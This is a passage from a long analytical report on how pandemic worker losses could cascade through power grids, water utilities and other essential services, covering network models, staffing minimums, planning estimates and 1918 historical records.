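The equation has a solution above zero only if kp is greater than 1, where k is the number of links per node and p is the fraction of nodes remaining. With four links per node, the network falls apart once 75 percent of its nodes are gone. Its largest connected piece shrinks smoothly to nothing as the losses approach that point.

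With two interdependent networks, a node has to stay in the main body of both, and the equation becomes

g = 1 − e^(−kpg²)

The share of nodes that still work is pg². This equation has a solution above zero only if p is at least 2.4554 / k, which is 0.614 when k is 4. The two networks therefore collapse once about 39 percent of the nodes are gone, and the share still working drops from 31 percent to zero. The table gives the share of nodes still working at different levels of damage, calculated from the two equations.

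| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

When initial damage is low, interdependence adds little to the losses, so modest failures give almost no warning of how close the threshold is. The collapse itself can also seem to level off for a while. After 40 percent of nodes are removed, 53 percent still work after the first round and 43 percent after the second. The decline then slows, with 27 percent still working after the tenth round, but the share falls to 11 percent by the 14th and zero by the 15th. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the cascade takes more rounds the closer the initial damage is to the threshold. The model does not predict whether a round would last seconds or weeks. In real services,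 that would depend largely on reserves.

A single network with a few heavily connected hubs survives random damage better than one whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. In the model, the opposite holds for interdependent networks, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

In a pandemic both networks would lose nodes at the start. If each loses a share q independently, a pair of partners survives only if both do, with probability (1 − q)². The share of surviving pairs falls below 61.4 percent when q passes about 22 percent. The threshold therefore drops from a loss of 39 percent of one network to a loss of 22 percent of each.

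### Objections to the network model

The 39 percent figure refers to sites that have stopped working, and a site can lose many workers before it stops. If every node were a control room that needs 12 of its 20 operators, losing 30 percent of staff would close about 11 percent of the nodes, and losing 40 percent would close about 40 percent. If both networks lost staff, they would collapse when about 34 percent of operators were gone, although the average room would still have 13 of them. But most real nodes are not control rooms. Many substations and phone masts have no permanent staff, so losing workers would close them only through missed repairs or a lack of supplies.

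Real networks also contain nodes that don't rely on the other network. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) extends the model to include such nodes. When few nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual. In the simplest case, where every computer relies on a power station, the collapse stays abrupt as long as more than about 21 percent of power stations rely on a computer. Below that level, the working part of the computer network shrinks smoothly to nothing. Even then, failures travel back and forth between the networks, so the total damage is larger than in a single network.

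This objection is weaker for networks spread across a landscape, where nodes link only to their neighbors. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines two square lattices, each with 16 million nodes, and finds that they collapse abruptly if they depend on each other at all. A single lattice falls apart after random failures remove about 41 percent of its nodes, while two fully interdependent lattices fall apart after about 17 percent. Power lines and pipelines look more like lattices than like random networks, although they are less regular.

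The model's random networks also have more links than real grids. Korkali and colleagues' model of the Polish high-voltage grid has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, so each node has about 2.4 links on average. According to Buldyrev and colleagues' equation, two fully interdependent random networks need slightly more links per node than that to hold together even before any damage. Real grids of this density work, so the fully interdependent random network cannot describe them accurately.

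The most serious objection to the network model is that it leaves out the flow of electricity and lets failures spread only through connections. In a power grid, electricity from a failed line shifts to other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. The model also treats dependence between the networks as purely harmful, although grids have communication links because operators use them to stop cascades.

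Korkali and colleagues built both features into a simulation. They joined the Polish grid to a communication network with nearly the same layout, removed 5 percent of the nodes at random, and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link. If a node had a working link to the control center, the simulated operators could see an overload there and reduce generation or demand to relieve it.

If communication nodes had perfect batteries to keep them running when the power failed, every additional link made the grid more robust. Every link also helped, though less, when a node's chance of failing rose with the share of local demand that had lost power. Additional links made the grid more fragile only in the extreme version, in which a power station shut down as soon as its communication node failed. Korkali and colleagues regard that version as far from how engineers design grids. In the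 purely connection-based model, the grid was safest with no links.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, also compared the two ways of spreading failure within a single network. The grid with realistic power flows was more vulnerable than the connection-based model implied, but its chance of surviving fell more gradually as the initial damage grew. The sudden collapse in the connection-based model may therefore be partly due to its simplifications.

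These results are less reassuring for a pandemic because the simulated control center always picks the best available action, as if a full and rested crew were on duty. Without operators, the communication links would lose much of their value, except for what automatic controls can do through them. Each simulated cascade also covers at most 30 minutes, and ordinary backup batteries last longer than that. In a blackout lasting days, the batteries would run down and the grid would behave more like the versions of the model in which the links help less. Nobody has run the simulation with a shrinking crew, and Korkali and colleagues point out that experiments with cascades in real infrastructure are impractical.

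### A model in which the nodes are people

*Infection-induced Cascading Failures* (Li and Saad, 2023) models failures that begin with infection, using two layers made up of the same people. In one layer, infection spreads between people who have contact with each other. In the other, each person's work depends on the work of certain others. A person stops working after being infected, or when too many of the people they depend on have stopped.

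In one example from Li and Saad, each person has contact with five people, relies on five others, and stops working when three of the people they rely on have stopped. Li and Saad raised the chance that an infected person passes on the disease in each time step. Large outbreaks began at about 14 percent. At about 16 percent, the work layer suddenly broke down completely, although only about 28.6 percent of people had been infected.

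If 28.6 percent of people are out at random, a given healthy person has about a 14 percent chance of having lost at least three of five supporters. In the first round, the people who have lost that many stop working too, which removes another tenth of the population and brings the total to about 39 percent. More people have now lost three supporters, and the process continues until nobody is working.

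Whether there is a jump depends on how many supporters each person has and how many of them can be lost. Li and Saad chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them in any workplace. They checked their equations against simulations of the same model, which confirms the mathematics but gives no evidence about real workplaces. The model includes the effect of infection on work but not the reverse, so a breakdown of hospitals, for example, cannot make the epidemic worse.

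In the model, workers who leave never return, even if they recover. Li and Saad justify this assumption on the grounds that an epidemic spreads quickly. It is too pessimistic for a mild illness, because the first workers to fall ill would be back before the last ones left. It fits deaths better, but then the share of people infected overstates the loss. If half of those infected died, the disease would have to infect about 57 percent of people to remove 28.6 percent of them permanently.

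The model can also represent vaccination or other protection. When Li and Saad optimized a limited supply of protection in a network of 63 people, the best plan gave nearly all of it to a few people at the start.

### Input-output models

Economists also study how failures spread between sectors with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Models built on these tables cover whole economies and use real data, but their results depend heavily on how a missing input is assumed to affect production.

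Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, used a model that measures each sector's inoperability, the fraction by which it falls short of planned output. A sector's inoperability has a direct part, caused here by its own absent workers, and a part that it inherits from the sectors it trades with. In the static version,

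q = A\*q + c\*

where q lists the inoperability of every sector, c\* the direct losses, and A\* how strongly each sector's losses affect the others. Suppose that absence directly costs the power and fuel sectors 10 percent of their output each, and that each also loses a fifth of whatever the other loses. Then q = 0.10 + 0.2q for both, and each loses 12.5 percent. If the direct loss doubles to 20 percent, the total doubles to 25 percent. Dependence makes every loss larger, but it cannot produce a threshold, because every term in the equation is proportional to the losses.

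Orsi and Santos simulated four-week influenza pandemics in Virginia that infected 15, 25 and 35 percent of the population, running each scenario 10,000 times. The worst-affected sector reached an inoperability of about 14, 24 and 34 percent. The expected economic loss rose roughly in proportion to the infection rate, from $4.6 billion in the mildest case to $7.7 billion in the middle one. After the mildest pandemic ended, it took another 63 days for every sector to recover almost completely.

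The model can only produce proportional losses, so these figures are no evidence that real losses would be proportional. The model also weights each sector by its reliance on workers, which is 46 percent for professional services and 4 percent for real estate. Those numbers suggest that reliance reflects a sector's spending on labor. A power company spends far more on equipment and fuel than on dispatchers, so by that measure it would barely need them. Orsi and Santos acknowledge that a lack of historical data makes their results hard to verify, and instead compare them with a Congressional Budget Office estimate of a 2.25 percent loss of output. *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* later applied the same type of model to work lost through illness, death and stay-at-home orders.

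*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) models 55 British industries day by day during the COVID-19 lockdown, without assuming that losses simply add up. An industry's output on any day is the smallest of three quantities: what its workers can produce, what its stocks of essential inputs allow, and what customers have ordered. What the workers can produce falls in proportion to their number, so an industry that loses 30 percent of its workers loses 30 percent of that capacity. No industry has a minimum crew, so any threshold in the model has to come from the inputs.

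Which inputs a model treats as essential therefore matters a great deal. Pichler and colleagues commissioned a survey of industry analysts, who judged whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. By this test, iron and energy are essential to steelmaking, but the restaurant meals a steel company buys are not. Traditional models either treat every input as indispensable, so that losing restaurant meals would stop steel production, or let inputs replace one another, so that the company could make steel with less iron by using more energy.

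An invented power company shows how much the choice matters. Fuel makes up 70 percent of its purchases, spare parts 20 percent and catering 10 percent. In a pandemic it has 80 percent of its workers and receives 90 percent of its usual fuel, half its usual parts and no catering. Once its stocks have run out, its output depends on the assumption about inputs:

| Assumption about inputs | Output |
|---|---|
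| Every input is indispensable | 0% |
| Fuel and spare parts are indispensable | 50% |
| Inputs can replace one another freely | 73% |
| Only fuel is indispensable | 80%, limited by workers |

Pichler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their full model. Bottlenecks had extremely strong effects when every input was indispensable, much weaker effects when inputs could replace one another, and intermediate effects when the model used the survey's ratings. Their preferred version treated inputs that analysts had rated between essential and inessential as inessential, because this fitted the data somewhat better, but they did not consider the question settled.

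The survey question also covers only two months, which is a sensible period for a workforce that returns after a lockdown. A power company can do without spare parts for that long, so they would probably not count as essential, but over two years they would. After mass deaths, more inputs would become essential as time passed, and a service that had seemed to need only fuel and operators would also need bearings, lubricants and the people who make them. The same loss of staff could then reduce output proportionally in the first months and cause a collapse later.

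Companies can also spread a shortage by rebuilding their stocks. In the model, an industry whose stock has fallen orders its usual amount plus a tenth of the gap each day. A company that normally keeps 20 days of supplies and is down to 10 would order twice what it uses. Suppliers that cannot meet all their orders divide what they have in proportion to order size, so a company that is rebuilding its stock takes supplies from one that needs them today. Pichler and colleagues found that reopening only a few industries could lower total output, because the supply chain was badly coordinated. A government could avoid some of this by having suppliers fill orders from waterworks and power plants first, which the model does not allow for.

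This model has been compared more closely with real events than the others here. It gave a fall in British output of 1.7 percent for the first quarter of 2020, against an early official estimate of 2 percent, and it agreed well with data on unemployment by sector. But the lockdown covered only the last nine days of that quarter. It also kept essential workers in their jobs, and Pichler and colleagues classed 67 percent of the workforce as essential. The comparison therefore tests the model on the closing of restaurants and shops, and gives little evidence about what happens when power plants and railways lose their staff.

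### From small blackouts to a large one

Denkenberger and colleagues describe in words how a severe pandemic could bring down an industrial society. Staff at essential services stop working because of illness, fear, quarantine or death. Over several weeks, small blackouts occur because electric utilities cannot quickly repair storm damage. Eventually electricity supply and demand fall out of balance, power plants shut down to prevent damage, and too few staff remain to restart them. The large blackout that follows stops telecoms, water, and oil and gas production. Without these, nobody can deliver the replacement parts the grid needs, so the blackout continues.

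The growing repair backlog and the shutdown of power plants are plausible, for the reasons given earlier, but the step from small blackouts to a large one is the least certain. Most storm damage affects local wires, which disconnects customers and lowers demand. Operators can usually respond to lower demand by generating less, as they did in Ontario in 2020. Small blackouts would lead to a large one only if faults also built up on high-voltage lines and in power plants, or if the control rooms no longer had enough people to keep the grid balanced. In the second case, the timing of the collapse would depend much more on the control rooms' minimum staffing than on storm damage.

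People's reactions could make that step more likely. According to *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures*, most research on cascades concentrates on physical connections and neglects cascades that start with people's behavior, such as sudden changes in demand. A repair worker whose home has no power or water has a reason to stay there and look after the family. Each blackout could then keep some of the people needed to end it away from work, an effect that none of the models above includes.

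Denkenberger and colleagues also consider ways to interrupt the sequence. Governments could send military personnel to fill vacant posts and, after the first small blackouts, warn people to store water. Responders could use a backup radio network to find out how far a large blackout extended and to help coordinate the response. But the researchers also suggest that in a severe enough pandemic, it could be rational for people to stay away from workplaces with a lot of human contact, which would worsen the staff shortage.

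The scenario is an illustration in a paper about whether preparing for a loss of industry is a better use of money than research on AI safety. The paper's numerical estimates concern that comparison and do not support the scenario's sequence of events. One of its two models draws partly on a poll of participants at an effective altruism conference. Several of the researchers work for or with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes such preparations. The scenario has no numbers for any of its steps, so it is unclear whether the large blackout would come after the loss of a tenth of the workforce or most of it.

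## Staffing rules and planners' estimates of the minimum

A modeler needs to know the smallest number of people who can run a power plant or a waterworks to predict when a pandemic would close it. Regulators have set some of these minimums by law, and operators and planners have estimated others. Estimates for waterworks range from a tenth to nine tenths of the staff.

### Minimum crews at nuclear plants

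The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a site with one running reactor to have at least four licensed people on every shift: two operators and two senior operators, who are licensed to direct the others. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. If someone falls ill or fails to arrive, plants can typically operate below this minimum for up to two hours while they find a replacement. After that, a plant cannot lawfully keep the reactor running unless the NRC grants it relief.

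Shutting the reactor down frees only half of this crew. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so someone has to keep cooling it, and the NRC still requires a senior operator and an operator on every shift. The plant must also have guards and firefighters on site at all times.

Limits on working hours determine how many people it takes to fill the four positions. Reactor operators may normally work no more than 72 hours in any seven days, and those on 12-hour shifts may average about 54 hours a week over a longer period. Over 30 days, the two senior positions require 120 twelve-hour shifts, as do the two operator positions. A person who averages 54 hours a week can work about 19 shifts in that time, so the plant needs seven people for each pair of positions, or 14 in total.

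In March 2020 the NRC offered temporary exemptions to plants that expected to run short of staff. Workers at exempted plants could work up to 86 hours in seven days if they had at least six days off in every 30. One person could then work 24 shifts in 30 days, so five people could cover each pair of positions. The exemption therefore cut the legal minimum from 14 licensed people to 10. Those ten would have nobody to spare for illness or training.

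### Certified operators on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, requires grid operators who make real-time decisions to hold its certificate. They earn it by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. Each company decides how many operators its control room needs.

A control room that is short of operators also has fewer options than a reactor that is short of staff. Other plants can usually replace a reactor's output if it shuts down, but if the people who balance a region's grid leave, someone else has to take over at once. NERC's standards call for backup control facilities, but these mainly guard against the loss of a building, because the same small group of operators would have to run the backup. The remaining choices are to have operators work longer hours, get help from a neighboring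 control center that knows the local grid, or use operators without a valid certificate.

Wormuth and colleagues report that in 2020 NERC relaxed some of its requirements and audits, and that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, announced similar measures. The two bodies also agreed to accept the pandemic as a reason for failing to obtain or renew operator certificates during most of that year.

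A company could still lose its operators quickly if it had to quarantine them. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, warn that energy organizations without sufficient plans could run out of control-room staff within a few weeks. Suppose a control room has six crews and each infection sends one crew home for two weeks. With one infection a week, each in a different crew, two crews are at home at any time and the other four can cover the desk by working 42 hours a week. With two infections a week, only two crews remain, each working 84 hours. With three a week, no crew remains, even though every operator might be alive and most of them healthy. Managers would therefore probably end the quarantine and accept more infections.

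### Estimates for waterworks and refineries

Planning papers sometimes give a fixed share of staff that a site cannot do without. Bienstock and Zenteno write that about 90 percent of the personnel at water treatment plants are critical to keeping the utility running, and that a refinery would have to shut down if it lost 30 percent of its staff. Both figures come from J. Hoffbuhr's "Utilities prepare for potential pandemic", a 2006 article in the journal of the American Water Works Association. Bienstock and Zenteno describe no survey, experiment or incident behind either number, so both are best treated as professional judgments rather than measurements. The refinery figure is weaker still because its source is a water-industry journal.

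Others in the water industry gave much lower numbers in the same year. *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015), a note from the US Department of Homeland Security, cites a 2006 survey by two water-industry bodies in which the sector classed roughly 41 percent of its workers as critical. Brian Good, director of operations and maintenance at Denver Water, estimated that his utility needed at least 110 of its 1,100 employees, or 10 percent, according to *Will the water still run during a pandemic?*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota. He expected them to supply 1.2 million customers without interruption, make major repairs and do limited meter reading, billing and computer support.

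If a waterworks needs 90 percent of its staff, it fails after losing just over a tenth of them. Vacations, training and ordinary illness can keep close to that many people away on a normal day, so the 90 percent figure cannot be a literal daily minimum. Denver Water estimated that it could lose nine workers in ten and keep operating, assuming the survivors had the right skills. Good had set up a cross-training program to make this more likely. Denver Water was also prepared to reduce its staff's workload by rationing water and temporarily closing two of its four plants.

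Much of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "critical." A worker who replaces corroded pipes is critical to a waterworks over ten years, but customers would not notice if that worker were away for a month. Counting every worker the utility would eventually need gives a figure near 90 percent, while counting only those needed this week gives a figure closer to Good's.

Small utilities can't shrink the way Denver Water planned to. In March 2020, Circle of Blue, a news organization that covers water, reported that the Sinclair Water Authority in Georgia had seven employees and served about 30,000 people, and that its plant manager feared an infection could easily overwhelm them. If each of the seven has a 40 percent chance of being away, independently of the others, there is about a 10 percent chance that fewer than three are left. Under the same assumptions, a utility with 450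 employees would almost never fall to the same share of its staff. Infection would probably also spread among the seven colleagues, which would raise the risk.

Most water systems are small. Eugene Henderson, who managed the public drinking water section of the Texas environmental regulator, told CIDRAP that about 80 percent of the state's systems served fewer than 3,300 households or businesses. He had repeatedly invited the state's 6,700 water utilities to join a free program in which they would lend one another staff and equipment, but fewer than 300 had joined.

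### A survey of critical workers

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, surveyed the sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, such as energy, water, transport and healthcare, and compared their staffing needs (NIAC 2007). Each sector defined its critical goods and services and sorted its critical workers into three tiers. The first tier held the workers most important to keeping the sector running.

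The share of workers placed in the first tier varied widely by sector. According to DHS, emergency services put more than 87 percent of their workers there, and healthcare put 51.8 percent, including every doctor, surgeon, dentist and nurse.

These shares are not minimum staffing levels. A hospital does not close when one nurse in ten is away, although by this count it has lost a tenth of its most critical nurses. Each sector also chose its own criteria, so the figures don't show that an ambulance service is more fragile than a hospital. The survey was part of an effort to decide which workers should get scarce vaccines and drugs first, so every sector had a reason to classify more of its workers as critical.

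### Forecasts of peak absence

Planners who have set a minimum staffing level still need to know how many people will be absent. The most common US assumption is that up to 40 percent of staff will be absent for up to two weeks. DHS traces this assumption to the federal government's 2006 implementation plan for pandemic influenza.

Other official figures are similar. The State of Connecticut's *Pandemic Influenza (Flu) Planning* tells water systems that 30 to 40 percent of their staff could be absent because they are ill, looking after others or afraid of infection. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Updating Emergency Response Plans (ERP) for Drinking Water & Wastewater Systems* advises planning for staff shortages of 40 to 60 percent. Bienstock and Zenteno cite a range of 20 to 40 percent from Hoffbuhr's article and a New Zealand government prediction of up to 40 percent.

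This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the guides repeat the same federal assumption. At least one source also overstates it. WaterISAC, the US water sector's center for sharing security information, says in a guide for utilities that the 2006 plan told organizations to expect 40 percent of the workforce to be absent during a pandemic. The plan said "up to 40 percent" and included a two-week limit.

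Planners have little evidence to check the figure against. DHS describes a review by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that found surveys suggesting 40 to 50 percent of healthcare workers and emergency responders might not report for work in a pandemic, but no consistent historical precedent for absence on that scale. Some of the officials the reviewers interviewed expected high absence, while others expected much less.

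The forecasts also describe a much smaller loss of work than mass death would cause. If 40 percent of workers stay away for two weeks, the employer loses an average of 0.8 weeks of work per worker, about 1.5 percent of a year's work. If 40 percent die, it loses 40 percent of the work every year until it has trained replacements. DHS's worst case was the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans, less than 1 percent of the US population at the time. A utility that can cope with the standard planning assumption has therefore prepared for a large temporary absence and a small permanent loss.

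### Official models of the grid and the railways

In *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations* (2007), DHS's National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center (NISAC) used models to estimate how such absences would affect essential services. It simulated pandemics as severe as seasonal flu, the pandemics of the 1950s and 1960s, and the 1918 pandemic.

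According to DHS, NISAC found that disruptions to the power grid were unlikely even in its most severe scenario. The model predicted harm only when absence was so extreme that losing a single operator idled a power plant. The control-room calculation has the same kind of threshold.

DHS adds that engineers design the grid to withstand the loss of any one power plant or line at a time. This protects the grid well if plants run out of operators weeks apart, because the grid can adjust after each closure. It helps much less if several plants fall below their minimum staffing in the same week, as they might when an epidemic peaks across a whole region. DHS considered a severe storm during a pandemic the greatest risk, because utilities normally borrow repair crews from one another after storms and might have none to lend.

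In NISAC's analysis, the railways reached their limit at a much lower level of absence. At a peak absence of 14 percent, which NISAC treated as a middling level, more trains could arrive at some of the largest US rail yards than the yards could send out. Delays could keep growing until staffing returned to normal, and the yards would then need more time to clear the backlog. In the simple queueing model, a crew would fall behind after losing 14 percent of its members if it was already busy about 86 percent of the time at full staffing, compared with 60 percent for the illustrative line crews.

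A region's power supply could thus depend on a rail yard that fails after losing 14 percent of its staff, even if the region's control rooms could survive a much larger loss. In 2014, coal generated 39 percent of US electricity, and about two-thirds of that coal traveled at least partly by rail. Utilities now burn less coal, so they are less exposed to this risk.

### What cross-training can and cannot do

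The Denver estimate depends on workers being able to do one another's jobs, but the law makes some jobs hard for others to cover. Kevin Morley, an analyst at the American Water Works Association, gave CIDRAP the example of a laboratory worker who tests the water samples that federal law requires. If that person were absent, a utility might need regulators to relax the testing rules temporarily.

Reactor operators are the clearest example of staff who are hard to replace. A license covers only one plant, and training for it typically takes more than a year of classes, simulator sessions and supervised shifts. To keep the license active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who misses that target must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under supervision before taking the controls alone again. An operator who has been ill for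 three months therefore needs a healthy colleague's help to return, and a license holder who has moved to an office job cannot fill in immediately.

A grid operator's NERC certificate is valid across companies, which makes transfers easier in principle, but a newcomer still has to learn which local lines overload first and which plants respond quickly. As with line workers, an employer that wants a substitute who can work alone has to begin cross-training long before a pandemic.

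Even perfect cross-training does not add anyone to the workforce. Suppose a site has 30 workers, ten in each of three jobs, and each job needs eight people, so the site can spare six. If nobody can switch jobs, the site stops when any one job loses more than two people. If everyone can do all three jobs, it stops only when it loses more than six people in total.

| Chance that each worker is gone | Site stays open, no cross-training | Site stays open, full cross-training |
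|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 97% |
| 20% | 31% | 61% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 2% |

At a 20 percent staff loss, full cross-training roughly doubles the site's chance of staying open. To stay open after a 40 percent loss, an employer also needs a lower staffing minimum, as in Denver Water's plan, or more staff to begin with.

### The 27 million workers in the ALLFED study

Mulhall and colleagues, who work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) and with the Oxford Biosecurity Group, tried to estimate the minimum workforce for a whole country. Denkenberger, whose scenario of spreading blackouts appeared in the previous section, is a co-author. They define vital workers as the minimum number of people "who are necessary for the basic functioning of society" and who probably cannot work from home.

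Mulhall and colleagues started from an estimate that 55 million Americans counted as essential workers during COVID-19, and reasoned that the number of vital workers must be smaller. Their upper bound is about 45 million, or 82 percent of the 55 million, and follows an earlier study that assessed individual jobs. It includes everyone in agriculture and healthcare and about two-fifths of workers in industry, services and the armed forces.

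The researchers built the lower bound of 14 million, or 25 percent, sector by sector. It includes all 110,000 essential water workers, because the researchers assumed that society could not spare any of them. It includes half of essential energy workers (660,000), because businesses would need much less power. It also includes a fifth of healthcare workers (3.3 million) and only a tenth of essential workers in critical manufacturing outside the production of protective equipment.

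They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and calculates the result. The central estimate was 27 million vital workers, with a 90 percent interval of 14 to 48 million. The interval reflects uncertainty in the inputs, but not possible mistakes about which jobs are vital.

The assumption about energy workers is an example. If demand for electricity falls by half, power plants burn less fuel and some can close, but a control room still needs someone at its desk around the clock, and crews still have the same length of power lines to repair. Mulhall and colleagues allow for this effect elsewhere in their study. They calculated that making and distributing protective equipment would use about half a percent of US energy, but assumed that it would take between 1 and 10 percent of energy workers to supply that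 energy.

The estimate also covers only the first three months of a pandemic. Mulhall and colleagues chose that period to give manufacturers time to increase production of protective equipment. They left the study of many suppliers for later work and did not look in detail at the workers who extract and refine fuel. Few fab workers would count as vital over three months, since the chips already in use would keep working. A country that wanted to replace its computers over the following years would need fab workers too.

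### Protecting the minimum workforce

Identifying vital workers helps only if they can work safely. Mulhall and colleagues considered a pandemic as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza, in which the disposable N95 masks common during COVID-19 would not protect people who work indoors with others. Most vital workers would need reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters, or powered respirators that blow filtered air into a hood or mask.

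The estimated need in the simulation was 33 million respirators, with a 90 percent interval of 16 to 65 million. Vital employers could quickly get about 7.1 million (4.2 to 12 million), roughly a fifth of the need. Even the high end of the supply estimate is below the low end of the need. Only 1.5 million of the available respirators were in national, military and hospital stockpiles. Most of the rest belonged to private companies, many of which use them against dust and fumes.

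The shortage looks less severe for the grid alone. Two respirators for each of the 660,000 energy workers in the lower-bound estimate would total 1.3 million, slightly less than the existing stockpiles. But hospitals and the armed forces hold most of those stocks and would want to keep them. The national stockpile holds an estimated 440,000 respirators, enough to give one to two-thirds of these workers if nobody else received any.

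Mulhall and colleagues therefore make five proposals. Governments should plan how to move respirators from non-vital companies to vital ones. Employers should improve ventilation, filter the air or disinfect it with ultraviolet light, and keep crews apart. They should also prepare safe on-site housing for key workers, as some utilities did during COVID-19, and pay them generously for the hardship. Governments should protect low-paid workers, for example by banning water and power shutoffs, since people who lose these services are more likely to be infected and to infect others. Finally, countries should plan how to meet basic needs if services collapse anyway, for example by running vehicles and generators on gas made from wood.

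Respirators and clean air prevent infections at work, while housing workers away from their families also prevents infections at home and during the commute. Housing requires no scarce equipment, but it works only if workers agree to it and nobody brings the infection in. Mulhall and colleagues did not estimate how many workers each measure would keep on the job. They interviewed eight people, four of whom had managed operations in vital industries, and describe their work as an initial analysis.

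### Legal minimums and physical limits

A legal minimum includes a margin for emergencies. A reactor's four licensed operators have to be able to handle an accident, but a smaller crew could probably keep it at full power on a quiet day, and automatic systems would shut it down if certain measurements went out of range. Losing the fourth operator therefore makes the plant unlawful to run without causing it to fail physically, and a plant that obeys the rule stops producing power.

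A government can change that threshold, as the NRC did with working-hour limits in 2020. In a severe pandemic it would have to choose between enforcing the minimum, which would cut the power supply, and waiving it, which would make an accident more likely. Repeated waivers could keep plants open for a long time, but each would reduce their margin of safety.

Operators' own estimates contain no such deliberate margin, and the published ones are usually untested and without a time limit. CIDRAP reported that water utilities could store only about three weeks' worth of chlorine, and Good acknowledged that his plan depended on his suppliers' plans. Wisconsin DNR's *Pandemic influenza*, a state guide for waterworks, recommends a three-month supply of treatment chemicals where possible. With either stock, 110 employees might be enough for Denver until the chlorine ran out. After that, the minimum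 would also have to include the people who make and deliver it.

Wormuth and colleagues concluded in 2020 that researchers still needed to find out how many employees an electric utility can lose before it can no longer perform critical functions. They also warned that problems caused by missed maintenance may take years to appear. Running a utility for a month with a skeleton crew is therefore weak evidence that the same crew could run it for three years.

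## What past epidemics did to essential services

Some past epidemics kept many workers away from essential services for days or weeks, so they provide a check on planners' estimates. In Philadelphia, one of the American cities worst hit by the 1918 influenza pandemic, executives at war plants reported in early October that 10 to 20 percent of their workers were ill, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania*. Over the whole epidemic, the city had 748 excess deaths per 100,000 people, or about 0.75 percent of its population. General Electric, the main employer in Schenectady, New York, reported that more than half of its workers were absent, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *The Great Pandemic*. Absence at a single site can therefore exceed the 40 percent that planners usually assume.

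### Telephone exchanges in 1918

In 1918 switchboard operators had to connect each telephone call by hand. They sat side by side in crowded rooms, where influenza spread easily. The number of calls an exchange could handle depended on how many operators came to work.

The most detailed record is from Jacksonville, Florida, where Southern Bell had 191 operators. According to the Associated Press (2018), 64 of them were sick on 7 October, 83 were missing on 9 October and 95 on 10 October. Calls were also increasing because more families had someone ill at home. The acting district manager placed newspaper advertisements asking the public to avoid unnecessary calls and experienced operators to volunteer, and a few operators volunteered.

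Companies elsewhere ran into trouble with fewer operators missing.

| Place | Operators absent | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 15% | Important calls hard to connect; appeal to avoid unnecessary calls |
| New York | 20% or about 33% | Appeal to make only urgent calls |
| Delaware | At least 25% | Shortage crippled service |
| Philadelphia | 27% | Company accepted only calls that the epidemic or the war made necessary |
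| Jacksonville | 34%, then 50% three days later | Appeal to avoid unnecessary calls |

The Atlanta figure comes from a timeline in the Influenza Encyclopedia, and the Delaware figure from *Telephone Operators Were Essential Workers in 1918*. The Philadelphia figure is less reliable because it comes from a company advertisement reproduced in a forum post, *The 1918 Spanish Flu*. For New York, *Chiffon Veils to Stop Influenza*, a news report from 15 October 1918 in Utah Digital Newspapers, gives 20 percent. *Number Please*, an article in the consultancy Korn Ferry's magazine, gives more than 2,000 operators, or a third, without naming a source. The two New York figures may describe different days.

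In these cases, service seems to have worsened gradually as staff were lost, rather than failing at a threshold. Atlanta's exchange was struggling with 15 percent of its operators away, while Jacksonville's still had 96 people at work after losing half. Only New York has a figure for the loss of service, and it is weak. According to Korn Ferry, the company cut service by 15 percent and halved the use of pay phones. That 15 percent cut was nearly proportional to the staff loss if a fifth of the operators were away, but less than half as large if a third were.

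Extra calls may explain why a loss of 15 percent did so much harm in Atlanta. Suppose that operators are normally busy 70 percent of the time. If call volume stays the same, they can keep up until 30 percent of operators are away. If it rises by a fifth, they can keep up only until 16 percent are away. Telephone companies could not train new operators within days, but they could ask people to make fewer calls. These appeals worked like load shedding on a power grid, since each social call that people gave up left an operator free to connect someone to a doctor.

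Fear also kept telephone operators away from work. Korn Ferry reports that thousands fell ill and many thousands more avoided the crowded switchboards. Losing telephone service made it harder to track the disease. When operators in St. Paul, Minnesota, went on strike in November 1918, local newspapers reported that the health department was hearing of fewer than a third of the city's new influenza cases.

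### Coal mines and government offices in 1918

Coal supply is the closest thing to a record of how the 1918 pandemic affected electricity, because American power plants depended on coal far more than they do now. Production managers in the coalfields reported to the US Fuel Administration, a wartime agency, on the week of 12 October. According to a newspaper summary in the archive Utah Digital Newspapers, they estimated these losses of output:

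| Coal district | Estimated loss of output |
|---|---|
| Central Pennsylvania | Just over 5% |
| Birmingham, Alabama | 15% |
| Charleston, West Virginia | About 20% |
| Knoxville, Tennessee | 25% |
| Hazard, Kentucky | 30–40% |
| Cumberland-Piedmont | About 50% |

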